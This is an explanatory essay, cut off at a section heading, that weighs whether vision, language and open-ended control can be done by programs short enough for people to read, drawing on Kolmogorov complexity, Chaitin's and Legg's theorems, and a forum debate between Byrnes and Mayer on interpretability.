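# Do vision, language and open-ended control have a program short enough to read?

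## The argument that some tasks have no short program

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out exactly. For many tasks, such as sorting a list or working out a tax bill, programmers write the instructions by hand, and other programmers can read them and tell what the machine will do. Nobody knows how to do this for some tasks that people find easy, such as counting the palm trees in a photograph. A 4K photograph is a grid of 3,840 by 2,160 points, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue, so the computer receives about 25 million numbers. The programmer has to write instructions that turn those numbers into a count. A rule that counts patches of green above brown also counts oaks. A rule based on the shape of the fronds fails at dusk, or when a bus hides half the tree. Each fix makes the program longer, and it isn't clear when the fixes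 would end.

In practice, these tasks are done by neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between, whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. A training program starts from random values, runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Here, "learning code" means the training program, which is short and written by people, and "learned content" means the parameter values it produces. The parameters are unlabelled, meaning that each is a number with no stated meaning.

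People have practical reasons to want systems more legible than neural networks. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, points out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, and that networks which predict DNA and protein sequences find patterns that give biologists little insight. Safety engineers would also like to know what a system will do before it does it. For decades labour was the obstacle to writing legible systems by hand, because the supply of programmers didn't grow exponentially as computing power did. AI systems that write code remove much of that obstacle, which raises the hope that they could replace networks with ordinary code that people could inspect.

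### Four premises

Against this hope stands an argument about length. It applies to any artifact, meaning the finished thing that does the task, whether that is a program, a rule set or a trained network. An artifact's description length is the number of bits it takes to write the artifact down completely in a fixed language. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Any artifact that does the task well must contain a great deal of information specific to the task.
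2. No rewriting removes that information.
3. People cannot read an artifact that long, where reading means working out from the text what the artifact will do and why, within a stated amount of effort.
4. Neither dividing the artifact into parts nor describing it more abstractly changes this.

If all four hold for recognising images, using language and acting in an open world, then any system that does these things well is unreadable, whether a person, a training run or an AI programmer produced it.

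Premise 1 is a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, however long that program runs. The case for it depends on what anyone can prove about that length, whether known short programs (exhaustive search, and learning code itself) already refute it, and how many bits vision and language turn out to need when researchers measure them. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for an artifact already close to its minimum length, but nobody knows how close a given network is. The practical test is how well AI-written programs do with no network inside them. The historical evidence on premise 3 comes from expert systems, which were large collections of rules that people wrote by hand. Premise 4 raises the separate questions of whether people can read a long program part by part and whether an abstraction, a shorter description that drops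 detail, can keep what a reader needs.

### Faithful to the task or to the network

The phrase "a readable version of this network" can mean two things. It can mean an artifact that does the task about as well as the best known system, by whatever method, and so is faithful to the task. It can also mean a description that reproduces what one particular trained network computes, including its mistakes, and so is faithful to the network.

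In the discussion under his forum post *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Johannes C. Mayer gives an example of a task that can be done by a much simpler program than the one a network learned. The task is modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clocks, where nine plus five is two on a twelve-hour dial. A network trained on such sums learned to do them with Fourier transforms, which break numbers into combinations of waves. Written in Python, that method is harder to follow than the obvious one-line program, which adds two numbers and takes a remainder. The one-line program is enough to do the sums, but understanding how this network does them still requires following the Fourier method.

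Much of the public debate is about trained networks rather than the tasks they perform. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues against trying to reverse-engineer networks into their working parts, because an advanced model's weights fill terabytes while an explanation people can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. It adds that if so short an explanation existed, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short, complete description of a good network would also be a short program for the task, because one could run it. So if a task has no short program, no network that does it well has a short, complete description. But a particular network may lack a short description even when the task has a short program that nobody has found, as the clock example shows.

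Premise 1 therefore needs only faithfulness to the task, and failures to decipher existing networks are weak evidence for it. A more relevant argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. AI Frontiers quotes him from a 2018 interview as saying that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. This argument from a long, unsuccessful search has some force, since able people did search. But they relied on human labour, and the hope is that AI programmers could find what they missed by doing much more work.

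### Why these tasks and not others

Sorting a list has a written specification: the output must contain the same items, in order. Anyone can check a sorting program against that sentence. Vision, language and open-ended control (acting over long periods in an environment whose situations nobody can list beforehand) have no comparable specification. People have to judge whether a picture shows a palm tree or whether a summary is fair. To find out whether a robot has mended the leak under an unfamiliar sink, someone has to run the water and see if it still leaks.

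Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *CAMUS* while trying to prove safety properties of the software in a self-driving car. They wanted to state formally that the car detects every pedestrian in every image, whatever the weather or the camera angle. That requires describing the set of all images that contain pedestrians, and no exact characterisation of what a pedestrian looks like exists. A method that read the number and positions of the pedestrians off any image without error would already solve the detection problem, so the specification is as hard to write as the program.

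They contrast this with a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose inputs include whether another aircraft is near and where it is. Engineers can write that system's safety requirements as inequalities between numbers, and other researchers proved several of them for a neural network that does the job. Proof was possible, even for a neural network, because the network received the other aircraft's position as input and did not have to work it out from images.

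They get around the problem by adding a simulator, a function $g$ that turns a list of settings $s$ (so many pedestrians, at these places, in this weather) into an image. Because $s$ specifies where the pedestrians are, one can then try to prove that a property $\Phi(s, f(g(s)))$ of the network $f$ holds for every $s$. Such a proof guarantees the property only for pedestrians as the simulator draws them. The information about what pedestrians look like is now in $g$, which someone had to build and which may have thousands or millions of variables.

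*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) finds the same gap well beyond driving. Its list of the limits of formal verification includes that many important tasks are hard to formalise and that a specification may be wrong even when a program provably meets it. The missing specification also matters for the argument about length. When a task has a short, checkable specification, people can read it and check the program against it, even if the program is long. For palm trees, they have neither a short specification nor a short program.

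### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording, two neuroscientists who also work in machine learning, gave the fullest early statement of the case in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They begin by noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while what it has learned after training is stored in millions of weights. Students understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

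Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go to explain why some tasks have no short program. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. Go allows more than $10^{10^{48}}$ games, or about $10^{1600}$ if one counts only plausible games of 800 moves with 100 options at each. Nobody knows a compact rule for judging at a glance how good a Go position is, and writers of instruction books have long tried to condense the game, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that very many rare rules together account for a large share of the skill, so a player who has learned any small number of them still has most of the improvement ahead.

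The number of possible games is weaker evidence than it seems that Go has no short program. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and large enough heaps allow as many possible games as one likes, yet the winning strategy fits in a line or two. Nobody has found such a strategy for Go, though one may exist. Go's rulebook also specifies the game completely, and a short program that played out every continuation to the end would play perfectly if it had unlimited time. The example supports a claim about judging positions quickly, which does not by itself extend to seeing and speaking.

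For those, the paper has a better argument, which is that the world is full of particulars. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and it seems unlikely that anyone is born knowing them. People have such knowledge about tens of thousands of kinds of object. Most of the information in a working model of human performance therefore has to come from the world, so the model can't be compressed if the world can't. Lillicrap and Kording contrast image recognition with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The part of the world relevant to that reflex is simple, and scientists have a good compact model of it. They also expect a system that does a broad range of things at human level to be harder to compress than a Go program or an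 image classifier, since people can do both.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a particular task. Nobody needs to know the song to spot a balloon in a photograph, though somebody talking about balloons might. A task could require far less incompressible detail than an adult knows, but we can only find out how much less by measuring it.

The two authors hedge their claim, writing that compactness has been necessary for meaningful understanding "at least so far". They also write that compressed approximations in complex domains tend to perform poorly, which bears on premise 4. They say they would be proved wrong by an intermediate language in which people could write code that directly constructs a strong image recogniser or Go player, with no learning. They allow that someone may find such a language, and suggest that if it is impossible, researchers might start looking for a proof,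 which they do not claim to have. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is blunter. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

### A hundred million weights or five million lines

A list of facts about balloons may be very long, but a person can still read any line of it. That stops being true when the entries are about things without names, a problem that came up in the exchange under Mayer's post in November 2024. Mayer wants to design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of having training produce them. The algorithms would stay fixed, only the system's model of the world would change, and people could reason about the whole system. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that either the programmer has to write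 facts like "tires are black" into the source code, which is hopeless in practice, or a learning algorithm has to work them out from unlabelled data. The second option produces a giant data structure full of entries such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36".

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, later added that even if somebody wrote in all the facts by hand, the code would be so long that it would still be inscrutable. For example, there are many types of tire, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when they get muddy.

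Mayer thought that entries of the ENTITY kind would already be a lot of progress over a neural network, whose internal structures people do not even understand. Byrnes's reply rests on an older debate about labels. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes a textbook diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of these wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Much of the diagram's apparent transparency comes from its labels. Replacing them with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the reader can no longer tell what the diagram means. Byrnes agreed in a comment, but added that a method needing 5 unlabelled parameters really is easier to understand than one needing 5,000. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither method is readable and the ratio hardly matters.

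He applied this to Mayer's project by comparing two image classifiers, a network of 100 million weights and 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He grants that the Python is less inscrutable but says the difference is not huge. His figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but they allow a rough estimate. At a hundred lines an hour, 5 million lines would take one reader 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A hundred readers could finish in three months if each could understand a share without the rest and somebody had worked out what the million names stand for. Length alone does not make the Python unreadable, so Byrnes's conclusion depends heavily on the missing labels and on premise 4.

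Mayer gave three answers. Code is a discrete structure, so people can prove things about it more easily than about a network. They can also transform it step by step to make it easier to understand without changing its behaviour. Finally, he recalled image-classification algorithms that perform worse than networks but are much more interpretable. He said they would be hundreds of lines at most, but that he had not looked at them closely.

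The last answer is the weakest by its own terms, because a program that does worse than the best networks is not faithful to the task, and premise 1 does not cover it. Byrnes objected that people recognise tens of thousands of categories of object, probably hundreds of thousands, so hundreds of lines would be far too few even at one line per category. He replied to the point about transformations that they lead only from "even more inscrutable" to "inscrutable", because an algorithm that captures a complex visual world cannot be arbitrarily simple. This reply restates premise 2 and somewhat begs the question, since how much a good rewriting would save depends on how much of a network's size the task requires.

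Byrnes argued that nobody can prove what an AI will do in the real world, because no formal proof system encodes that world. The work of Girard-Satabin and colleagues supports him. It also removes part of Mayer's advantage, since they find that networks have no loops and so are quite easy to translate into logical formulas, although solving the formulas can take a great deal of computation. But a perception task lacks the specification that a proof needs, and rewriting the network as Python does not supply it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* argues that a machine-made proof too long for people to inspect just forces them to trust the machine. They need not trust the machine that wrote the proof, because a small, well-tested program can check it, though that program cannot check whether the statement proved is the one people cared about.

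Mayer concedes that a world model is uninterpretable by default because it is so large. His remaining hope is to change the code that generates the model so that whatever the code learns must have certain properties, much as banning the "goto" instruction makes C programs easier to follow, whatever they are for. Byrnes doubts that the low-level format of a world model has much to do with the properties that matter for safety, such as the difference between advising a person and manipulating one. Mayer admits that understanding the algorithms would not directly reveal which properties to require.

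## The shortest program for a task, and what can be proved about it

Byrnes and Mayer disagree about how far anyone could shrink a trained network by rewriting it, and the answer depends on how short a program for the same task can be. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed an exact measure of this, usually called Kolmogorov complexity. They defined it for strings of symbols, so it needs some adapting before it applies to a task like recognizing palm trees.

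### Pi and coin flips

Fix a programming language and write every program in it as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that takes no input, prints $x$ and stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is the machine that runs the programs and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Running time does not count, so a slow program is as good as a fast one of the same length.

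The first million decimal digits of pi take up about 3.3 million bits and have no obvious pattern. Yet a few lines of code can compute them by summing a series, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a couple of thousand bits. By contrast, a million fair coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that contains the whole list and prints it, which takes slightly more than a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counting argument for this. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but at most $2^{n-c}$ programs of $n-c$ bits or fewer, and each program prints at most one string. So at most a fraction $2^{-c}$ of the strings have a program that saves $c$ bits. The chance that a million fair flips can be shortened by even 20 bits is less than one in a million.

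How complicated something looks is a poor guide to the length of its shortest program. In *Surprises in Logic*, the mathematician John Baez (2016) gives the example of a program of less than 4 kilobytes that produced an animated video of an alien planet on an ordinary Windows machine in 2009. He adds a friend's caveat that some of the operating system and graphics drivers ought to count too. However, drawing a planet is a different task from recognising one.

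The value of $K(x)$ depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can be run in another by putting an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so for any two languages there is a number $C$ such that the two values of $K(x)$ differ by at most $C$ for every string $x$. For long strings this difference is usually negligible.

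$C$ stops being negligible if somebody designs the language around the task. Suppose a version of Python had a one-letter command that ran a particular image classifier with 100 million weights. The classifier would be one letter long in that language, but $C$ would be about as large as the classifier, because an interpreter for the language written in ordinary Python would have to contain it. The claim that a task has no short program is therefore meaningful only for a language chosen without the task in mind. The problem comes up in practice. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, studied how little information it takes to adapt a trained language model to a new task. They treated Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so library code did not count toward a program's length. They admit that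 one could abuse this rule by moving a whole program into a library, and say they did not.

### From a string to a task

A task is not a string. Photographs keep coming, and a program that gets 99% of them right may be good enough, and far shorter than a perfect one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give both facts as reasons why plain Kolmogorov complexity suits machine learning badly. Their replacement describes a task by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores each answer. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program whose average score reaches a given target. For answers that are simply right or wrong, one can state it with an error tolerance $e$:

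$$C_e(T) = \min\{\,|P| : \Pr[P(x) \text{ is wrong}] \le e\,\}$$

where $x$ is an input drawn from the task's distribution. Kolmogorov complexity is the special case with no input, no tolerance and a single correct output.

A program for a task such as recognising palm trees has to answer for one photograph at a time, without seeing the others. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* why the length of the shortest such program can't be measured by taking a large set of photographs and finding the Kolmogorov complexity of the string of correct answers, given the photographs. If the photographs without palm trees happen to come first, the string is a run of noes followed by a run of yeses, and two numbers describe it completely, however hard palm trees are to recognise.

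The tolerance matters a great deal. If 1% of photographs contain palm trees, a program that always answers "no palm tree" is 99% accurate, so $C_{0.01}$ is a single line of code, though nobody would say that this line recognises palm trees. The fault lies partly in how the formula counts errors. If we instead average the error rates on photographs with and without palm trees, the one-line program has an error of 50%. The distribution of photographs matters too, since a program that does well on holiday snaps from Florida may do badly on botanical gardens in winter. The complexity of "recognising palm trees" therefore depends on the photographs, the way of counting errors and the tolerance.

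Achille and colleagues draw the dependence on error as a curve, which Kolmogorov called the structure function. For each program length $t$, the curve gives the lowest loss (a measure of error on a set of labelled examples) that any program of length $t$ or less can reach. Their example is telling airplanes from fireplaces. A very short program can count blue pixels, which is right fairly often because airplanes tend to have sky around them, but it fails on a fireplace painted blue. Longer programs can pick up more of what distinguishes the two, and the loss falls quickly. Once a program has captured everything the examples have in common, it can reduce the loss further only by memorising the leftover cases one by one. This adds one unit of program length for each unit of loss removed, so the curve is a straight line from there on.

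If the labels are random, the whole curve is that straight line. A program that reproduces a million random labels has to be about a million bits long, and yet there is nothing to learn from them. A long artifact may therefore owe its length to structure in the task or to memorised accidents, and only the structure helps with new photographs. (Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, makes a similar separation for observers with limited computing time.)

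In the argument about readability, the artifact must be faithful to the task, so the tolerance $e$ is roughly the error of the best known system. The claim that vision has no short program is about tolerances this small, and it is compatible with quite good programs of a few hundred lines. If Mayer remembers correctly, the image classifiers he has in mind belong at larger tolerances. The argument depends on how steeply the required length rises as the tolerance shrinks. If the task is heavy-tailed in the way Lillicrap and Kording suspect, the length would keep rising for a long time, since each rare kind of case needs its own few bits and covering it removes very little error.

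The definition fits open-ended control less well. A robot's actions change what it sees next, so the distribution of inputs depends on the program under test. One fix is to treat a whole episode as one input, with a randomly chosen starting situation, and score the outcome. But this requires specifying the possible starting situations and their probabilities, and in an open world nobody can list all the situations.

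### Almost every function is long

A simple counting argument seems to show that the programs must be long. There are $2^{100}$ black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, because each of the 100 pixels has two possible values. A yes/no function assigns an answer to each picture, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ such functions. A table of $2^{100}$ bits can specify any one of them. By the same count as for the coin flips, fewer than one function in a million has a program even 20 bits shorter than its table.

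Allowing some errors shortens the program only slightly. A program that may be wrong on 1% of the pictures can stand in for every function that differs from it on no more than 1% of them, but by a similar counting argument, almost every function still needs a program about 92% as long as the full table.

But "more than half the pixels are black" is also a yes/no function on the same pictures, and it fits on one line: `sum(pixels) > 50`.

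The counting argument is correct for functions picked at random from all possible ones, but those are not the functions people want programs for. A random function gives unrelated answers to two pictures that differ in a single pixel, so, as in the random-label task, there is nothing to learn. The functions people care about are constrained by how they arose. Objects produce similar images from one moment to the next, people sort them into kinds that are useful to them, and a brain of limited size has to be able to do the sorting.

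Every task in this debate is already a rare exception. A network of 100 million weights, at 16 bits each, is 1.6 billion bits long. That is smaller than the table for a 10-by-10 picture by a factor of nearly $10^{21}$, and networks of roughly this size can handle photographs with millions of pixels. So recognising objects takes an enormously shorter program than a typical function on photographs. The dispute is about the remaining range, from one line of code to about a billion bits, and the counting argument does not determine where in that range a task falls. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that for any given length, some task needs a longer program, but this does not settle whether recognising palm trees is such a task either.

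### Why nobody can calculate it

If counting does not help find the shortest program, brute-force search may not either, because some programs run forever and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. The search would run all programs in order of length and stop at the first one that does the task. If a 300-bit program has been running for a year, it may be about to print the right answer, or it may be stuck in a loop.

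A different search method would not get around this. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could calculate $K(x)$ for every $x$. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The extended program would still be little more than 100,000 bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists. The complexity of tasks can't be calculated in general either, because it includes Kolmogorov complexity as a special case.

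People can bound the complexity of a task from above. Anyone who writes a program that does the task within the tolerance has shown that the shortest such program is no longer than theirs. A trained network also gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that the complexity of a task is at most the complexity of the model's weights, plus the length of the shortest program that does the task when given those weights, plus a constant. They could estimate only the length of the program given the weights. They say that the complexity of a task with no model to start from is difficult to estimate, and they leave it unmeasured. They also warn that their estimates are upper bounds, since someone may discover shorter programs.

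Other researchers replace the uncomputable quantity with something they can calculate. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) keeps Kolmogorov's trade-off between length and error but replaces the length with a computable proxy. Achille and colleagues also build a computable version, related to how much information a network's parameters hold. On common datasets it falls steeply and then follows a straight line, as expected. These proxies are useful for comparing tasks, but a task with a high proxy value may still have a short program.

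### Chaitin's theorem

$K$ can't be calculated in general, and Chaitin showed that even in the particular cases people care about, they can't prove a lower bound on it above a fairly low limit. By contrast, mathematicians can often settle particular cases of other problems that have no general method.

His theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every proof. The usual axioms of set theory are an example. For any consistent formal system that can express a reasonable amount of arithmetic, there is a number $L$ such that the system cannot prove "$K(x) > L$" for any particular string $x$. Yet all but finitely many strings have complexity greater than $L$, and according to the online mathematics reference nLab, the system may even be able to prove this general fact.

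Baez gives the proof in a form that needs little background. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one that ends in a statement of the form "$K(x) > L$", then prints that $x$ and stops. Let $u$ be the length of the part that generates and checks proofs. Writing the number $L$ into the program takes about $\log_2 L$ bits, and joining the pieces takes a small constant $k$. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, one can choose $L$ large enough that

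$$u + \log_2 L + k < L$$

If a proof of the desired form existed, this program would find one and print an $x$ that had been proved to have no program as short as $L$ bits. But the program that printed it is shorter than $L$ bits. So there is no such proof, provided the system proves no false statements of this kind. Chaitin's *Computational Complexity and Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* gives a version that measures programs by the number of states in a Turing machine. He points out the resemblance to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than ten million characters" names that number in fewer than ten million characters.

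The limit $L$ is only slightly larger than the proof-searching program. If that program takes 20,000 bits, writing down $L$ adds about 15 more. People often put $L$ at a few thousand bits. Chaitin calculated that for one version of the language LISP it is at most $N + 2359$ bits, where $N$ is the length of a program that encodes the axioms. Bruce Smith, a programmer, guessed when Baez asked him that a few hundred lines of code would be enough, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression, which is tens of thousands of bits. An odd choice of language or axioms can make $L$ arbitrarily large or small, but with any ordinary choice it is far smaller than the 1.6 billion bits of the network above.

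The theorem also applies to tasks. Suppose there were a proof, for some $L$ above the limit, that no program shorter than $L$ bits correctly labels at least 99% of a particular list of photographs. A short program could search for the first proof of this form, whatever list it concerns, and read the photographs and correct answers out of it. By looking up each answer, the program would score 100% on that list with fewer than $L$ bits, which contradicts the proof. So no benchmark that can be written out in full can be proved to need a program longer than the limit. For a task nobody can write out, such as recognising palm trees wherever they occur, there is no formal statement to prove.

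Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for a proof that nobody can write a strong image recogniser directly. The plainest version would be a lower bound on program length with no limit on running time, and no such proof exists for any finite test. A limit on running time would make a proof possible in principle, because one could run every shorter program up to the limit, but even at 1,000 bits there are more than $10^{300}$ programs.

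Chaitin's theorem gives little support to the hope for a readable program, because a lower bound on program length can be unprovable and still almost certainly true. After flipping a fair coin a million times, we can be almost certain that no program under 999,980 bits prints the result, although nobody will ever prove it. We can be this confident because we know how the string arose. Nobody has an equally clean argument for a network's weights, since training is nothing like a series of coin flips and may well leave the weights very compressible. Baez says he would like to see a program of a few kilobytes that produces a video of the big bang, the formation of planets, the evolution of life, and finally someone writing that very program. He can't prove it possible, and nobody can prove it impossible. The same is true of a program of a few kilobytes that counts palm trees, so the case against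 it has to rest on evidence, such as how the best upper bounds change as people work to lower them.

### Predictors and the sequences that defeat them

Lower bounds on program length exist for some requirements that no finite list captures. The one that comes up in arguments about AI is from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). Solomonoff's theoretical predictor learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a predictor that computers can run could be nearly as simple and general.

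In his set-up, a predictor is a program that receives the bits of an infinite sequence so far and predicts the next one. It has unlimited time and memory but must always give an answer. It learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

His Lemma 3.3 is that every predictor $p$ gets every bit of some sequence wrong. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what $p$ predicts from the bits before it. If $p$ always predicts 0, the sequence is 1111... If $p$ first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 101010... The sequence is not much more complex than $p$, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of $p$ and a few instructions for flipping its predictions.

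Probabilistic guesses do not help, since the next bit can always be chosen as the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg compares it with a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning method must make assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

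Theorem 4.3 follows in a few steps. Suppose $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. By the lemma there is a sequence that $p$ does not learn, and it must have complexity greater than $n$. But that sequence is at most a constant more complex than $p$. So

$$K(p) > n - c$$

for some constant $c$ that depends on neither $p$ nor $n$. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

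Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact. A predictor of about $n$ bits, plus a term that grows like the logarithm of $n$, learns all these sequences. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and follows the first whose output agrees with the data. Its only long part is a single number, the count of those programs that go on producing output forever. With that number, the predictor can tell when it has waited long enough for the others to drop out. The extra length therefore encodes information about which programs get stuck, rather than about objects in the world.

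By Lemma 3.2, however, one simple predictor can learn individual sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. Legg's example is a long random string followed by zeros forever, which a predictor that always guesses 0 learns as soon as the random part ends. A more interesting case is an encyclopedia repeated forever. The sequence is about as complex as the encyclopedia, but a short program can learn it by detecting the repetition and copying from one cycle earlier.

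Theorem 7.1 applies Chaitin's argument to predictors. For any consistent formal system of the right kind, there is a number $m$ such that, when $n$ is greater than $m$, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which Theorem 4.3 rules out. Legg puts $m$ at around 1,000 for reasonable choices. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

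### Legg's theorem in the debate about AI

In August 2025, Byrnes asked whether inscrutability was always inevitable, and a participant in the discussion cited Legg's paper as proof that it was. On this reading, a computable learner can predict or act on complex sequences only if it is equally complex, so AI systems will become more complicated as they improve, and their learned parts will become harder to interpret.

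Lemma 3.2 contradicts the first step as it stands. The encyclopedia copier is a very simple computable learner that predicts a very complex sequence. Theorem 4.3 applies only to a predictor that learns *all* sequences up to complexity $n$, including those built to defeat it, and no AI system needs to learn all of them. A network that recognises every palm tree on Earth may still fail on a sequence built by flipping its own answers, but that failure wouldn't make it worse at recognising palm trees. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) returns to these results and concludes that there is no hope for a computable learning algorithm general enough to learn all computable data.

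Legg infers that the sequences only a long predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute. His Lemma 6.2 proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit. (The predictor works by trying out programs, which takes far too long to be practical.) If the processes that produce photographs and sentences can be computed in anything like a practical amount of time, predicting their output does not require a long program.

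A defender of the forum argument could reply that real systems have to be fast. Legg notes that his proof still works for measures of complexity that take computing time into account, so a predictor under a speed limit can't be short and also learn to predict every sequence that short, fast programs generate. This version of the argument is better because the speed limit rules out the lemma's predictor, which is far too slow. But it still applies only to predictors that must succeed on every such sequence, and the world may contain only a small, easy selection of them.

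The other gap is that Legg's theorem bounds the length of the predictor's own program, which corresponds to the learning code, whereas the forum argument is about what the system has learned. In Legg's set-up, the predictor gets the entire history as input at every step, so the copier can look things up in the encyclopedia without containing it. Mayer's plan for short, fixed algorithms that build a large world model is also consistent with the theorem, because the world model doesn't count toward the length of the program.

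Legg, Poland and Zeugmann also state a result, which they credit to Solomonoff, on how data can make up for missing code. A learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each an initial weight, and predicts with a weighted average, shifting weight towards the hypotheses that fit. If the true hypothesis is on the list with initial weight $w$, the learner's total expected error over an unlimited run is at most $\log(1/w)$, where the error at each step is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. A natural choice is to halve $w$ for every extra bit in a hypothesis's description. The total error is then limited by the description length of the true hypothesis or, as they put it, by the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it to the learner.

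The forum argument can be repaired by applying it to the finished network. A deployed network can't consult its training data, so its weights must contain whatever it needs from that data, apart from what a user supplies. Similarly, if the encyclopedia copier had to continue after one cycle with its history erased, it would have to contain the encyclopedia, or at least a compressed version. This is because it would now be a program that prints the sequence, and no such program is shorter than the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The participant's conclusion then follows directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, without Legg's theorem. But it holds only to the extent that the task requires something as long as an encyclopedia, which is premise 1 of the argument about length.

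## Short programs that do exist: exhaustive search and learning code

According to premise 1, any artifact that does a hard task well must contain a lot of task-specific information. If running time doesn't count, this is false for chess and Go, because a page of code that searches every continuation plays both games perfectly. The premise is also doubtful for neural networks, because a few pages of learning code can rebuild a network of any size from its training data. Yet a person can't tell what the system will do by reading either kind of program, which suggests that the argument needs a different measure of length.

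### Perfect chess in a page of code

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a computer can choose a move by assuming that each side always picks its best continuation. In Python, the core of the method takes four lines:

```python
def value(position):
    if game_over(position):
        return result(position)
    return max(-value(p) for p in next_positions(position))
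```

`result` is −1, 0 or 1 for a loss, a draw or a win for the player whose turn it is. The last line tries every legal move, computes the new position's value to the opponent, reverses the sign and keeps the highest value. The rest of the program is the rules of chess, which take only a few hundred bytes according to Finzi and colleagues. So perfect chess has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most several thousand bits.

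*Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) goes through Shannon's estimate of how long a program would take to choose its first chess move by exhaustive search. A player has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives $1000^{40} = 10^{120}$ variations. At one variation per microsecond, the first move would take more than $10^{90}$ years. Hsu adds that computers are now about $10^8$ times faster, which still leaves more than $10^{82}$ years.

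Shannon also considered the opposite design, a dictionary of every possible position with the right move beside it. It would answer at once but would be too large to store. Every practical chess program falls between these extremes, using some extra length to save time.

Exhaustive search can also be applied to vision, given a renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description of a scene. To count the palm trees in a photograph, a recogniser could go through all possible scene descriptions, starting with the most probable, and draw each one until a drawing matches the photograph. It would then count the palm trees in that description. The search adds only a few lines, so with unlimited time a recogniser need not be much longer than a renderer. But a renderer has to specify what palm trees and everything else look like, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues found with their simulator of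 pedestrians. Nobody knows how short a good renderer can be.

Finzi and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility, that a much simpler program could model natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics. They expect the computation to be too large for any physical observer to carry out. Even with unlimited time, the program would have to locate the Earth in its simulation. If chance played a part in history, the program would also need a record of the relevant chance outcomes, because the laws alone don't determine details such as whether someone wrote a famous song about red balloons.

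### Replaying the training

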